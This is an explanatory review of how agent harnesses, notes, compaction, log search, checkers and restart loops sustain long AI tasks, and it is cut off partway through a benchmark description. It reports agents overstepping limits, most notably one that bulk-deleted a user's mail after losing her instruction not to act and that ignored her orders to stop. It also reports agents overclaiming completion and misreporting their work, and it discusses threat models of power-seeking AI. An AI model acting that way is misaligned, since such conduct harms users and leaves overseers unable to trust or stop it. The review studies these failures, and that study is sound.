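# External memory, scaffolding and context management as sources of long-horizon AI coherence

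## Context windows, harnesses and the idea of a coherence threshold

A language model is a program that reads and writes text in tokens, units that are often a word or part of a word. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed while people use the model. Developers use such models to build AI agents, systems that write software, search the web or manage a simulated business for hours or days at a stretch. The model cannot do this alone, so ordinary software around it, which engineers call the harness or scaffold, builds the text that the model reads, runs its tools, stores the results and calls it again.

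An agent's ability to stay coherent over long tasks could come from the model's weights, the harness or both. The source matters for safety because a programmer can change a harness without retraining the model.

### One step of an agent

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, follows the usual sequence. Suppose a user wants a diagram added to a project's README file. The harness first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the current working directory and, at the end, the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which returns either a finished answer or a request to run a tool, such as a command that prints the README. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the request and its output to the end of the prompt, and sends the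 whole prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message for the user.

The model's weights do not change between these calls. If the agent's tenth action reflects what the README contained, that is because the README's text is still in the tenth prompt. Codex resends the entire history with every call. A provider can store the conversation on its own servers and reuse cached computation for the unchanged part of a prompt. This reduces traffic and saves money, but it does not give the model a memory of its own.

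Grootendorst (2026), in *A Visual Guide to Agent Harnesses*, draws the same boundary. According to him, the model turns text into text, and the harness is everything around it. He compares four open-source harnesses and concludes that the same model in each makes "four completely different agents". The basic mechanism is still small. A teaching harness that he and a co-author wrote has about 600 lines of Python.

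### How long work strains the context window

Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process in one call, including both the prompt and the reply. Each step of the loop adds text, so long work fills the window. If a tool call adds 2,000 tokens on average, a window of 200,000 tokens is full after about a hundred calls, and Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of calls in a single turn of conversation. The harness must then drop old material, replace it with a summary (compaction), or keep it in files and search them when needed (retrieval). In each case, the model continues with less than the full record in its window.

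Performance also tends to decline well before the window is full. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) uses the term "context rot" for the model's loss of accuracy in recalling information as tokens accumulate. Anthropic offers two reasons. In the transformer, the architecture behind these models, every token can bear on every other, so *n* tokens make *n*² pairs. Training data also contain more short sequences than long ones, so models are trained less on connections between distant parts of a text. Anthropic describes the decline as gradual rather than sudden.

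*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four openly available models on three sets of difficult questions that required searching through many documents. The models had context windows of roughly 200,000 to 256,000 tokens, and the study classified how each run ended. As runs grew longer, accuracy fell sharply and two endings came to dominate: the model gave up, or it gave a wrong answer while its reasoning recorded unresolved doubt. On one question set, BrowseComp, 53% of Qwen3.5's runs ended in one of these ways, and none of them ran out of context space or permitted turns.

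Harder questions produce longer runs, so some of that fall in accuracy reflects difficulty. Better evidence is that these endings were also common among failures on questions that a model answered correctly in at least four out of five attempts. The contents of the context window also mattered. Among runs of similar length, those with more unsuccessful attempts on record were generally more likely to end this way. Prompting the model to continue made almost no difference.

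A bigger context window helps. *EdgeBench* (2026) compared Opus 4.8 with a 200,000-token window and a million-token window on 42 long tasks, keeping the external files and harness the same. The model scored 5.8 points higher with the larger window after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve, so the external files had not made up for the smaller window.

### Coherence and skill at a single step

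Coherence means keeping to one goal over many steps, with later actions consistent with earlier findings and decisions. An agent can perform each step well and still lack coherence.

Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, described such a case in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog. She had asked an agent running on the OpenClaw harness to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, the instruction disappeared in the process, and the agent set about deleting her mail in bulk. She sent it several messages telling it to stop and finally ran to the computer to halt it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* carries the same account, which is Yue's own. The agent had no trouble with the searching and deleting. It had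 lost a constraint from earlier in the session. (Compaction accounts for the missing instruction, though not for the orders to stop that had no effect.)

Safety instructions may be especially likely to be lost when an agent's history is compressed. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, points out that a method that keeps what is relevant to the task will tend to drop a prohibition that has not yet come up. The survey also describes goal drift, in which the agent's objective shifts while its individual actions remain competent.

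In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) had nine models follow a hidden chain in which the agent had to inspect each link to discover the next. The smallest, Llama-3.2-1B, failed every trial even when the chain had two links. This was a failure of skill, and a notes file would do little for a model that cannot manage the basic operation. Qwen2.5-72B, by contrast, succeeded in every trial at two and four links, but in only 13% of trials at sixteen.

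Independent errors at each step can produce the same pattern as that second result, without any forgetting, drift or other loss of coherence. If an agent gets each step right with probability *r*, independently of the other steps, it gets *H* steps right in a row with probability *r*^*H*. With *r* at 0.99, that is 90% for ten steps and 37% for a hundred. Mittal found that a curve of this kind fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success held up until some critical length and then dropped.

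Evidence of lost coherence has to show that a step the agent could do early in a run goes wrong later because of what happened in between. Mittal reports that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. The drop is ambiguous because in some of the tasks one early mistake makes every later answer wrong. The abandoned searches that Xia and colleagues recorded are clearer evidence, because the models had shown that they could answer some of those questions.

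Mittal also argues that the number of dependent steps, not the length of the text, drives the decline. When models performed the same operations with a shortened history, success fell faster as tasks grew, with a slope of −0.69 log-odds per doubling of the number of steps, compared with −0.44 without the shortening. That result supports the narrower conclusion that this way of shortening the history removed information the models needed. The tasks were synthetic, and the models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are much less capable than those of late 2026.

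Crowded context windows and steadily accumulating errors don't explain every breakdown. *The Horizon Gap* cites Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business over more than 20 million tokens. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs that collapse into a "meltdown" loop from which it rarely recovers. These collapses are not clearly related to how full the context window is.

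How much a harness can repair depends on what caused the failure. It can put a lost instruction back into the prompt, but it can do less when the model misjudges a step despite having every relevant fact in the prompt, unless a separate check catches the mistake.

### Time horizon

The most widely used measure of progress on long tasks is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an AI completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, explains how it estimates this in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task, fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

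A time horizon of two hours therefore does not directly measure how long the AI runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, and an agent could loop for a week on a simple job without having a time horizon of a week.

METR's tasks require coherence. METR counts only work that people could not trivially split up, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks. Its typical long task resembles debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes problems that make sense only given the earlier attempts.

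METR's time-horizon measure still depends partly on skill. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and varied on the rest. Random slips at the same rate on every task would not produce that split. The consistent failures look more like missing skills or recurring faults in the set-up. METR also uses a small set of trial tasks to choose a harness for each model before the main measurement, so the result describes the model in that particular harness. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons in other fields may differ greatly.

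### The threshold claim

The idea that coherence has a dangerous level comes from work on how AI systems might escape human control. In an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith sets out the conditions an AI must meet before it would seek power in the way these scenarios assume. It must be able to make plans, act on them, and recognise that power would help. It also needs what he calls "adequate execution coherence", meaning that its later behaviour is coherent enough to carry out the plan it chose rather than drop it for other priorities. People often fail at this too, and he gives the example of someone who resolves to go to the gym every day and then doesn't.

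Carlsmith's list also includes an "adequate time horizon", by which he means how far ahead an AI's motives reach, not METR's measure. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit in principle from hacking into extra computers, but it may not have time to do so.

On this view, harmful goals matter much more once a system can pursue them steadily over long periods. Carlsmith gives no figure for "adequate", and the word "threshold" makes the idea sound more exact than it is. The coherence needed presumably depends on the plan, since stealing one password takes less persistence than gathering resources for months. His account also requires that seeking power look better to the AI than its alternatives, given its chance of success and the consequences of failure. He thinks existing agents have weak execution coherence and expects it to increase by default, because companies want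 systems that can finish a week-long coding project or run a business.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) identifies a powerful system pursuing "an undesirable long-horizon goal" as the most worrying risk. The researchers had not yet seen goal misgeneralisation, in which a system carries the wrong goal over from training, produce such a goal. In an April 2026 risk assessment, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe its model Claude Mythos Preview had "dangerous coherent goals", though it had observed a willingness to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks.

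None of this requires the coherence to come from the model's weights. Carlsmith applies his conditions to the agent as a whole, even when it is made of modular parts. A commenter on the post *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* argues that a model with no goals of its own shows nothing worrying by itself, but that combining it with a harness that keeps asking for the next step towards some end may produce a system that pursues that end in a concerning way. Another commenter objects that anyone can redirect such a system by changing its prompt, whereas arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control what the AI pursues. This objection is strongest where people write the prompt and can inspect it, and weaker if the agent writes most of the notes and plans that fill its own later prompts.

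A new harness could push an existing model past a dangerous level of coherence, with the weights unchanged, only if the model has ability that current harnesses fail to bring out, which researchers call an overhang. The formula for compounding errors gives a rough baseline for how abrupt the crossing would be. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row. At 99.5% the number is 138, and at 99.9% it is 693. Halving the error rate about doubles the length of work the agent can finish, so small improvements to a harness would bring modest gains. A sudden jump would need a single change that removed most of the remaining errors.

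## How notes, retrieval and compaction carry work across context windows

When a task outgrows the context window, the harness has to choose what the model will read next. *The Horizon Gap* points out that researchers often conflate task length, context window size and the memory of the whole system, although each can vary without the others. A harness that chooses well can get a model with a small window through a very long task, for example by summarising heavily. Even a model with an enormous window has no lasting memory if every session starts blank.

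### The comparison with computer memory

The usual way of thinking about external memory goes back to *MemGPT: Towards LLMs as Operating Systems* (Packer et al., 2023). A computer has a small, fast working memory and a much larger, slower disk. Its operating system moves data between the two so programs can use more memory than the machine physically has. The MemGPT system treats the context window as the working memory and outside storage as the disk, and the model moves data between them by calling tools.

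Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026), in *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, rebuilt a version of this design to compare with their own. The rebuilt version gives the model a notepad of up to 4,000 characters that always stays in the window, an archive where it can store and look up passages, and a search over every earlier message. As the window fills, the harness inserts a warning that old messages will soon disappear and that the model should save anything it needs. At the limit, the harness cuts the history to about half the window, and the model writes a summary of the removed messages.

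When a program tries to read data that the operating system has moved to disk, the system fetches it automatically. A language model has no equivalent mechanism, so if a fact has left the context window and nothing still there refers to it, the model has no cue to retrieve it.

Harnesses use five main methods, often several at once:

| Method | What the agent keeps | Who decides | When | What can go missing |
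|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes file | Whatever the agent writes down, in a file outside the window | The model | During the work | Anything it did not write down |
| Dropping old tool outputs | A record of each tool call, without the result | A fixed rule in the harness | At a token limit | Results that the tool cannot produce again |
| Compaction | A summary in place of the history | The model writes it; the harness sets the limit and the instructions | Usually at a token limit | Exact values, wording, and rules that seemed irrelevant |
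| Context reset with a handoff | A handoff document and any saved files | Usually the model that is finishing | At the end of a session or subtask | Anything outside the handoff and files, often the reasons for decisions |
| Complete log with search | Everything, outside the window | Nobody at the time of writing; the model when it searches | When a need arises | Details that the agent does not think to look for |

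### Notes files

A notes file is the simplest form of external memory. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide for developers who use Anthropic's models, describes a memory tool with commands to view, create, edit, rename and delete files. The developer supplies the storage and the model determines what goes into it. The tool does nothing unless the model calls it.

The main advantage of notes is that they outlast the session. For example, suppose a research agent is comparing animals used to study ageing. If it notes in one session that the killifish is the shortest-lived vertebrate in use, it can start the next session from that finding instead of working it out again.

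The agent has to write its notes before it knows which facts it will need, so it can easily leave out something that turns out to matter. It can also write down something false. In *The State of Context Engineering*, Breunig (2026) uses the term "context poisoning" for an error that enters the context window and that the model then cannot get past. His example comes from Google's tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro on the game *Pokémon Red*. Gemini was playing the original game, in which the player must give a thirsty guard lemonade, but it spent many hours looking for tea, the drink used in the 2004 remake. A false entry in a notes file could do the same damage for longer, because the agent rereads the file at the start of each session.

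### Dropping old tool outputs

An agent's window fills mostly with material it has fetched, rather than its own reasoning. He's research agent read eight documents of about 41,000 tokens each and ended with 335,279 tokens in its window. The documents made up 96% of that, and the agent's commentary less than 2%. With a 200,000-token window, the run would have stopped at its fourth call, just after the agent fetched the second batch of four documents.

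The harness can replace old tool results with a short placeholder while keeping a record of each call. Anthropic's version starts by default at 100,000 tokens and keeps the three most recent results. The method follows a fixed rule, so it needs no extra model call. In a demonstration by He with three documents, clearing two of them cut the history from 128,740 tokens to 43,060.

He calls this method lossless because the agent can run the tool again, but this recovers the original output only if the source, such as a file, hasn't changed. It can't recover the old version of a web page that has since been updated, or a test result from before the agent edited the code.

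### Compaction

In compaction, the harness prompts a model to summarise the session, then replaces the history with the summary. Anthropic's version starts at 150,000 tokens by default. Its standard instruction is to include whatever would help the model continue, including the current state and next steps. Developers can substitute their own instruction, and some now train models to write better summaries.

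In one test, a research agent ran with compaction set to start at 180,000 tokens. A summary of 2,783 tokens replaced the history, and the agent finished the task with fewer than 6,000 tokens in its window. A check of the summary for six details found all three facts central to the task, such as the lifespan of a laboratory worm, but none of the three figures from appendix tables.

This was a single run. The check only looked for strings such as "18" and "60" anywhere in the summary, so a match could be accidental. The misses are stronger evidence, because a figure that appears nowhere in the summary was lost.

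An instruction can be lost in the same way, as happened when Summer Yue's agent began deleting her mail. One protection is to keep standing rules in a file that the harness reloads after each compaction. *What survives /compact in Claude Code*, a small test by the developer rulestack, found that the project's main instruction file came back after all eight compactions. The text of a skill, a set of instructions that the agent had loaded earlier in the session, was missing after two of them. Eight trials by one developer are too few to reliably estimate how often this happens, but they show that reloading can fail for some kinds of instruction.

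### Context reset with a handoff

Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026) explains that when a session with the coding agent Pi outgrows the context window, the model rejects the next request. The first remedy it lists is to start a new, empty conversation, which on its own discards everything the agent has learned. A handoff is a document written in the old session for use in the new one, typically covering the goal, the finished work, the remaining work and the approaches that failed.

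A reset and compaction are very similar. In SUPO, a compaction method that Yang and colleagues tested, the model resumes with only the original task and its own summary, which is close to a fresh start. In practice, people use the two differently. A reset usually hands work off in a file, so a person or a program can check it before the next session begins. A reset can also come at the end of a subtask, whereas compaction triggered by a token limit may interrupt one.

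An empty context window contains none of the failed attempts that Xia and colleagues linked to models giving up. It also reduces the tendency of some models to wrap up early near the context limit. But if the handoff document lists a broken feature as working, the model in the next session may trust it without checking and build on the mistake.

### A complete log searched on demand

The other methods all involve choosing what to keep before anyone knows what the agent will need. A complete log puts off that choice. In Yang and colleagues' GrepMem system, the harness adds every message and tool output to a plain text file. The context window is still compacted, but after the first compaction the model gains a tool for searching the file.

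The tool is named after grep, a command that finds lines matching a pattern. The tool returns ten matches at a time with a line of surrounding text, or just the number of matching lines. Other systems, including the original MemGPT, search by meaning. They convert each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and fetch the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the query. This method can find paraphrases, but it requires an index and an additional model. Pattern search needs neither, though the agent has to guess words that appear in the log.

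A log is also useless if the agent cannot open it. *The locked chat* (EshAlora, 2026) describes a fictional thriller played out with Claude models over more than 6,000 messages. The app compacted the chat at least six times and, after the earlier compactions, told the model where to find a full transcript. After a compaction in late September, Claude Opus 5.5 had lost recent scenes and guessed wrongly about one of them. The model reported that when it tried to read the older text, it got only a notice that the content was redacted. EshAlora blames a safety filter. This is one user's report, and part of it relies on what the model said about itself.

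### How small losses add up

A long job goes through many compactions, so a small chance of losing information at each one matters. Suppose, for illustration, that a job produces 3 million tokens and the harness compacts the history whenever it reaches 160,000 tokens, leaving a 10,000-token summary. The first compaction comes after 160,000 tokens and each later one after another 150,000, which makes 19 in all.

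If a detail from the start of the job survives each compaction with probability *p*, independently of the others, it survives all 19 with probability *p*^19. That is about 0.38 when *p* is 0.95 and about 0.83 when *p* is 0.99. For the detail to have a 95% chance of lasting to the end, *p* would have to be about 0.997. A detail that first appears halfway through goes through only ten compactions, so it has about a 60% chance when *p* is 0.95.

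Nineteen compactions is a reasonable number. In the research sessions Yang and colleagues ran with a much smaller context window, the two methods that used SUPO's summaries averaged 25 to 27 compactions.

The assumption of a constant, independent chance of survival is more doubtful. The check by He suggests that central facts survive easily while obscure ones disappear at once. A fact already in a short summary probably also has a better chance of surviving the next one. Both effects would concentrate the losses in the first compaction. The formula also ignores distortion, since "probably fixed" can become "fixed" without anything seeming to be missing.

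*CliffCompaction* (Dettmers, 2026) describes a method that avoids summarising summaries. It shortens or drops text but never rewrites it. Each pass discards the previous compacted version and works from the original content, so errors cannot build up from one pass to the next. But space is still limited, and a smaller share of the original fits as the job gets longer.

Dettmers reports cost savings of up to 50% with equal or better results on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. In sessions of more than a million tokens, agents using the method also kept improving code for graphics chips, raising the speedup from 2.23-fold after 200 steps to 3.58-fold after 400. These results show that agents can work on long tasks without rewritten summaries, but they don't measure how many details survive.

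With a complete log, the detail itself is safe and the uncertainty moves to the search. If an agent has an 80% chance of thinking to look and a 90% chance of choosing a pattern that matches, it recovers the detail 72% of the time, whether there have been two compactions or nineteen. (These figures are also invented.)

Knowing when to search a log is harder for an agent than searching it. A log would have preserved the exact wording of Yue's instruction not to act until told, but an agent with no trace of the instruction in its context window would have had little reason to search for it. Logs work best for things the agent knows it is missing, such as a figure it remembers looking up. A prohibition is safer in text that the harness adds to every prompt.

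### When to compact

Waiting longer before compaction means fewer summaries but more context rot as the window fills. In the illustration, raising the limit from 160,000 to 400,000 tokens would cut the number of compactions from 19 to seven. The detail with a 0.95 chance of surviving each compaction would then survive to the end with probability 0.70 instead of 0.38.

Developers have not settled on the context length at which to compact. Spletzer (2026), in *Autocompact at 400k Feels About Right*, reports that Claude Code began offering a 400,000-token limit even for models with million-token windows. He welcomes the limit as a guardrail but tries to keep his own sessions below 200,000 tokens.

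A token limit also triggers compaction regardless of what the agent is doing. Compaction during debugging may remove an error message that the agent is still using, though the same message might be worthless ten minutes later. Wang and Akella (2026) argue in *Agent Harnesses Need Their eBPF* that agents should have more control over such decisions. Their harness, ext, lets an agent write rules for its own execution, and a verifier checks each rule before it takes effect.

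Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin had Opus 5.5 build a social network server similar to Mastodon with a context budget of 100,000 tokens. They compared standard Claude Code with ext's compaction and concluded that the timing of compaction decided whether the build finished. Bad timing can end a job, because Claude Code stops a session if the window refills right after compaction three times in a row. But the researchers ran each setup only once, so chance could explain the difference.

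### What GrepMem improved

Yang and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, training a separate copy of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, under each of five strategies. Every copy had a window of 32,768 tokens and received the same reinforcement learning on 4,000 practice episodes. The first strategy kept the full history and stopped when the window was full. The second dropped old tool outputs, the third used SUPO's summaries, and the fourth used the MemGPT-style design. The fifth, GrepMem, added the searchable log to SUPO's summaries.

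The tests covered different kinds of memory. BCP-Multi gives the agent three difficult research questions at once and a collection of 100,000 documents. AMA-Bench tests the agent on recordings of other agents' work. The agent can search the recording throughout in the file version, but in the stream version it receives the recording in pieces and gets the questions afterwards. In ContextBench, the agent receives between 33,000 and 968,000 tokens of records, then must either give the exact value stored under a key or find and count entries in a log.

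The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after training.

| Strategy | BCP-Multi | AMA-Bench file | AMA-Bench stream | ContextBench values | ContextBench log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history until full | 0.0 → 0.2 | 22.4 → 38.3 | 26.2 → 26.6 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Dropping old outputs | 18.6 → 34.8 | 42.3 → 44.5 | 42.1 → 44.9 | 13.3 → 20.7 | 5.5 → 6.6 |
| SUPO summaries | 45.2 → 38.1 | 45.5 → 45.5 | 41.7 → 45.2 | 10.9 → 13.9 | 6.6 → 6.6 |
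| MemGPT-style | 34.4 → 39.9 | 45.4 → 46.4 | 46.1 → 45.4 | 95.8 → 99.9 | 48.9 → 50.0 |
| GrepMem | 40.9 → 46.9 | 46.9 → 46.3 | 45.8 → 46.1 | 93.9 → 97.4 | 75.0 → 95.3 |

On ContextBench, GrepMem reached 95 to 97% after training, while the lossy methods (summaries and dropped outputs) reached at most 21%. The MemGPT-style design isn't lossy because, like GrepMem, it keeps a searchable history. It slightly outscored GrepMem at retrieving exact values but did far worse on the log questions. Its search counts whole messages, whereas GrepMem's counts individual lines, so part of GrepMem's lead on the log questions probably comes from a tool that suits the test.

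The log made little difference on the AMA-Bench stream, where the four methods that could continue past a full window finished within 1.2 points of one another. Many of the stream's questions concern causes or changes of state, which a summary can preserve. GrepMem also used 2.3 times as many tokens as SUPO on this test.

The result on research questions is less certain. GrepMem beat SUPO by 8.8 points after training, but SUPO was 4.3 points ahead before training. SUPO's score also fell from 42.9 to 38.1 between the last two evaluations, so the size of the gap depends partly on which version of the model the researchers reported.

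The scores before training are the most direct evidence on whether software alone can bring out ability a model already has. With identical weights, adding the log and search tool to SUPO's summaries raised recall accuracy from 11% to 94% on exact values and from 7% to 75% on log questions. The average on the other three tests, which covered research and analysis, rose only from 44.1% to 44.5%. The study used one small model, and larger ones may make better use of what they retrieve.

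### A memory scaffold that did not help

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) got a much less favourable result in *Beyond pass@1*. They gave ten open models 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. The tasks would take a person from under five minutes to more than two hours, and each model tried each task three times with each of two harnesses. The basic harness ran the ordinary loop with the conversation history. The other added a scratchpad where the model could save notes at any point, and inserted all of them into the prompt at every turn.

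The researchers scored each attempt from 0 to 1 by how much of the task the agent completed. On tasks that take people more than half an hour, the scratchpad helped none of the ten models. The study classes six as harmed and four as unaffected. Kimi K2.5's score fell from 0.85 to 0.71, and Mistral 24B's from 0.71 to 0.58.

Two of the six models that the study classes as harmed lost 0.03 after rounding, the same as a model it classes as unaffected. The other four lost 0.06 or more and are the clear cases.

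Khanal and colleagues attribute the harm to overhead. Saving a note uses one of a limited number of steps, and the growing scratchpad takes up space in every prompt.

The scratchpad mostly repeated information that the model could already read, because the harness had not summarised or cleared the history. A cap of 120,000 input tokens per attempt also kept the scratchpad runs far shorter than ContextBench's longest streams. GrepMem, by contrast, gave the model access to text that had left its window. This suggests that external memory helps when it supplies missing information and otherwise hinders the model. Consistent with this, after training, GrepMem beat plain summaries by less than a point on the AMA-Bench file test, where every method could search the original recording.

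That explanation reconciles the results reasonably well, but neither study tested it directly. The studies used different models and tasks, and they also counted memory use differently. Khanal and colleagues counted each saved note as a step, while Yang and colleagues allowed up to ten replies per episode that only searched the log, without counting them as turns. A direct test would give the same model both a scratchpad and a searchable log, count the use of each in the same way, and vary only whether the history still fitted in the window.

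## How planners, checkers and restart loops keep an agent on its task

An agent can have every fact it needs in its context window and still fail because it stops too soon. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined the 45 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks that the model Kimi K3 failed in the openJiuwen harness. Lost memory was an unlikely cause, since the harness had compressed the agent's context in only one of the benchmark's 63 tasks. The agent mainly lacked a reliable way to check that it had finished. In three cases it noticed a discrepancy during its own checks, blamed something outside its work, such as a defect in its test code, and stopped.

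*Push Your Agent* (2026) separates two kinds of early stopping. In a false completion, the agent claims to be finished but has produced fewer valid results than the task requires. In premature stopping, it ends the run or asks the user a question without claiming to be finished. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents often leave requested work undone and give misleading reports about it. The study suggests, without testing the idea, that training may have rewarded agents for appearing to finish, because a grader can prefer a report of full completion to one that discloses missing work.

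Some agents quit when they have nearly finished a task. In 14 runs on *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), the agent had earned at least 75% of the available score and quit with plenty of time left, although running out of time was the most common failure overall.

To keep agents on task, harness designers use written plans, a rule that the agent works on one item at a time, separate checkers, subagents for side tasks, and loops that restart an agent after it stops.

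### Anthropic's two-agent design

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) combines several of these parts. Anthropic had run Opus 4.5 in a loop with compaction and asked it to build a clone of claude.ai. The agent tended to attempt the whole app at once and run out of context partway through a feature. In the next session, it had to guess what the undocumented, half-written code was for. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see how much already existed and declare the job done.

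Anthropic's solution was to give the first session a different opening user prompt from the later ones. It calls the first session the initializer agent and the later ones coding agents, but they all use the same system prompt, tools and harness.

The first session expands the user's request into a feature list, which had more than 200 entries for the claude.ai clone. Each entry describes a feature, gives steps for testing it and starts out marked as failing. The session also creates a progress file and a script that starts the development server, and it makes the first commit in git, a system for saving and restoring versions of code.

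Every later session follows the same routine:

1. It checks which directory it is in, then reads the git history and progress file to see what earlier sessions did.
2. It reads the feature list and picks the most important feature that still fails.
3. It starts the server and tests the basics. For the clone, this meant opening a chat, sending a message and getting a reply. If something is broken, it repairs that first.
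4. It builds the chosen feature and tries it in a browser, as a user would.
5. It marks the feature as passing only after careful testing.
6. It commits the code with a descriptive message and adds a summary to the progress file.

Working on one feature at a time makes it less likely that the agent will run out of context with several features half built. The feature list helps keep the agent from deciding too early that the project is finished, because it shows which features still fail. The startup script means the agent doesn't have to work out how to run the app in each new session.

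The browser test addresses another failure. Without explicit instructions, Claude would test a feature's code in isolation or send requests straight to the server, then mark the feature as complete without noticing that it did not work in the app itself. Anthropic reports that browser tools improved performance dramatically, but it gives no scores with and without them. Even with these tools, the agent could not see the browser's built-in alert boxes, and features that relied on them tended to have more bugs.

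The feature list works only if the agent doesn't tamper with it. Anthropic's prompt allows a session to change only the field that records whether a feature passes, and forbids removing or editing tests. The company chose JSON, a structured data format, for the list because the model was less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary text. Prabaker and Wilson (2026) point out in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* that the format doesn't prevent the agent from overwriting the list.

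A detailed plan can also do harm. Prabaker and Wilson of Anthropic explain that a list of hundreds of features could force later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions. Anthropic's later harness, which has a separate planner, generator and evaluator, therefore keeps the plan at a higher level.

Agents' own plans are often incomplete too. *LoopsBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 112 projects, each divided into units that depend on one another and have their own tests. The plans the agents recorded captured only some of these dependencies. In every type of loop tested, agents sometimes broke units that had already passed their tests. The basic test that Anthropic's design runs at the start of each session can catch some of this damage before the agent builds on it.

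### Separate checkers and subagents

In the two-agent design, the session that builds a feature also decides whether it passes. Anthropic later reported that agents asked to evaluate their own work tend to praise it confidently, even when it is obviously mediocre to a person. A separate checker has its own context window and instructions, so it does not start from the builder's account of the work.

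A checker separate from the builder can still be too lenient. In early runs, Anthropic's checker found real problems, then produced reasons to approve the work anyway. An engineer had to go through several rounds of reading its logs, finding where its judgement differed from his own and revising its prompt. Anthropic still found it far easier to make a separate checker sceptical than to make a builder critical of its own work.

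*StructAgent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that had to fill a spreadsheet with the host cities of three machine-learning conferences from 2013 to 2019, 21 in all. The harness treats an agent's claim to be done as a proposal, which a checker reviews. When the agent claimed to be done with only eight cities filled in, the checker kept the task open until all 21 were there. An agent without the checker looked up some cities correctly, but it pasted a search query into one cell, left many others blank and ran out of steps.

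Checking is easy when the task amounts to filling 21 cells, but in most work the agent doesn't know exactly how its result will be judged. *Finding the Right Fit* notes that none of the harnesses it studied shows the agent the acceptance test during a run. The agent therefore has to devise its own test, and if that test misses a requirement, work that passes it can still be wrong.

A checker may also be unable to perceive what it needs to judge. Prabaker and Wilson describe a music-production app whose checker could set the tempo, enter a melody and build drum tracks, but could not hear the result. People who listened thought the app was well developed but the music was poor.

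Subagents can help keep side work from crowding the main context window. A subagent could read fetched documents in its own window and return a report of a few hundred words. The main agent would then depend on that report, and a detail missing from it would be as hard to recover as one lost in compaction.

Subagents can also save money. Prabaker and Wilson describe using a stronger model to plan and cheaper ones for delegated work. In its 2025 post, Anthropic left open whether a team of specialised agents would do better than a single general one.

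### Loops that restart the agent

The basic agent loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool, so a premature claim of completion can end hours of work. In *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), if items remain on the to-do list when the agent signals completion, the harness adds a message prompting it to deal with them. *Push Your Agent* describes a stricter gate, in which an external program counts valid results and the harness doesn't end the run until the count reaches the target. This keeps an unsupported claim from ending the run, but it doesn't make the model better at the work.

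An agent that keeps running may still achieve little, as when Xia and colleagues prompted models to continue failing searches. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), researchers left coding agents running on their own for tens of hours. Compaction kept them within the context window, but after a few hours the agents became less active and often fell into idle loops.

Starting a new session every hour helped. Five minutes before each session ended, the harness prompted the agent to update its memory files. Whenever the agent tried to stop early, the harness sent an automatic reply that began "Please don't stop." The researchers expect these measures to become unnecessary as agents improve.

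The best-known restart method is the Ralph loop, created by the developer Geoffrey Huntley. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) describes it as a short script that repeatedly gives an agent the same prompt, each time with an empty context window, while all progress stays in files. Such a loop takes little engineering. Osmani estimates in *Long-running Agents* that a developer can build a working version of a long-running agent in an evening with a script and a JSON file.

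A plugin for Claude Code shares the Ralph name but, according to Prabaker and Wilson, keeps the agent in one session and uses compaction. A stop hook, which is code that runs when the agent tries to finish, sends the agent back to work until it meets a completion condition or reaches a maximum number of rounds. The plugin addresses early stopping but doesn't give the agent a fresh context window.

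Restart loops also need limits. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes loops that keep making model and tool calls because no effective limit covers them. The usual protections are caps on turns, time, retries and spending. The harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* also checks for repeated calls to the same tool with identical inputs. Its developers added this check after seeing agents repeatedly try to read a file that did not exist.

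Li and colleagues tested an outer loop that continued the run after the agent's first stretch of work. With the loop, Opus 4.7 in Claude Code completed 28 of the 112 projects instead of 19, and GPT-5.5 in Codex completed 24 instead of 16. Weak models gained little in absolute terms. GPT-4o went from two projects to four, and Qwen2.5-72B completed none either way. Continued runs also use more compute, so these gains reflect the extra compute as well as persistence.

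### EdgeBench's continuation experiment

*EdgeBench* offers a test with the time held fixed. Its researchers gave GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 12 hours on each of 14 tasks under three set-ups:

- The base harness ran one continuing session. It already had a stop hook to prevent early exits, and it resumed automatically after a crash.
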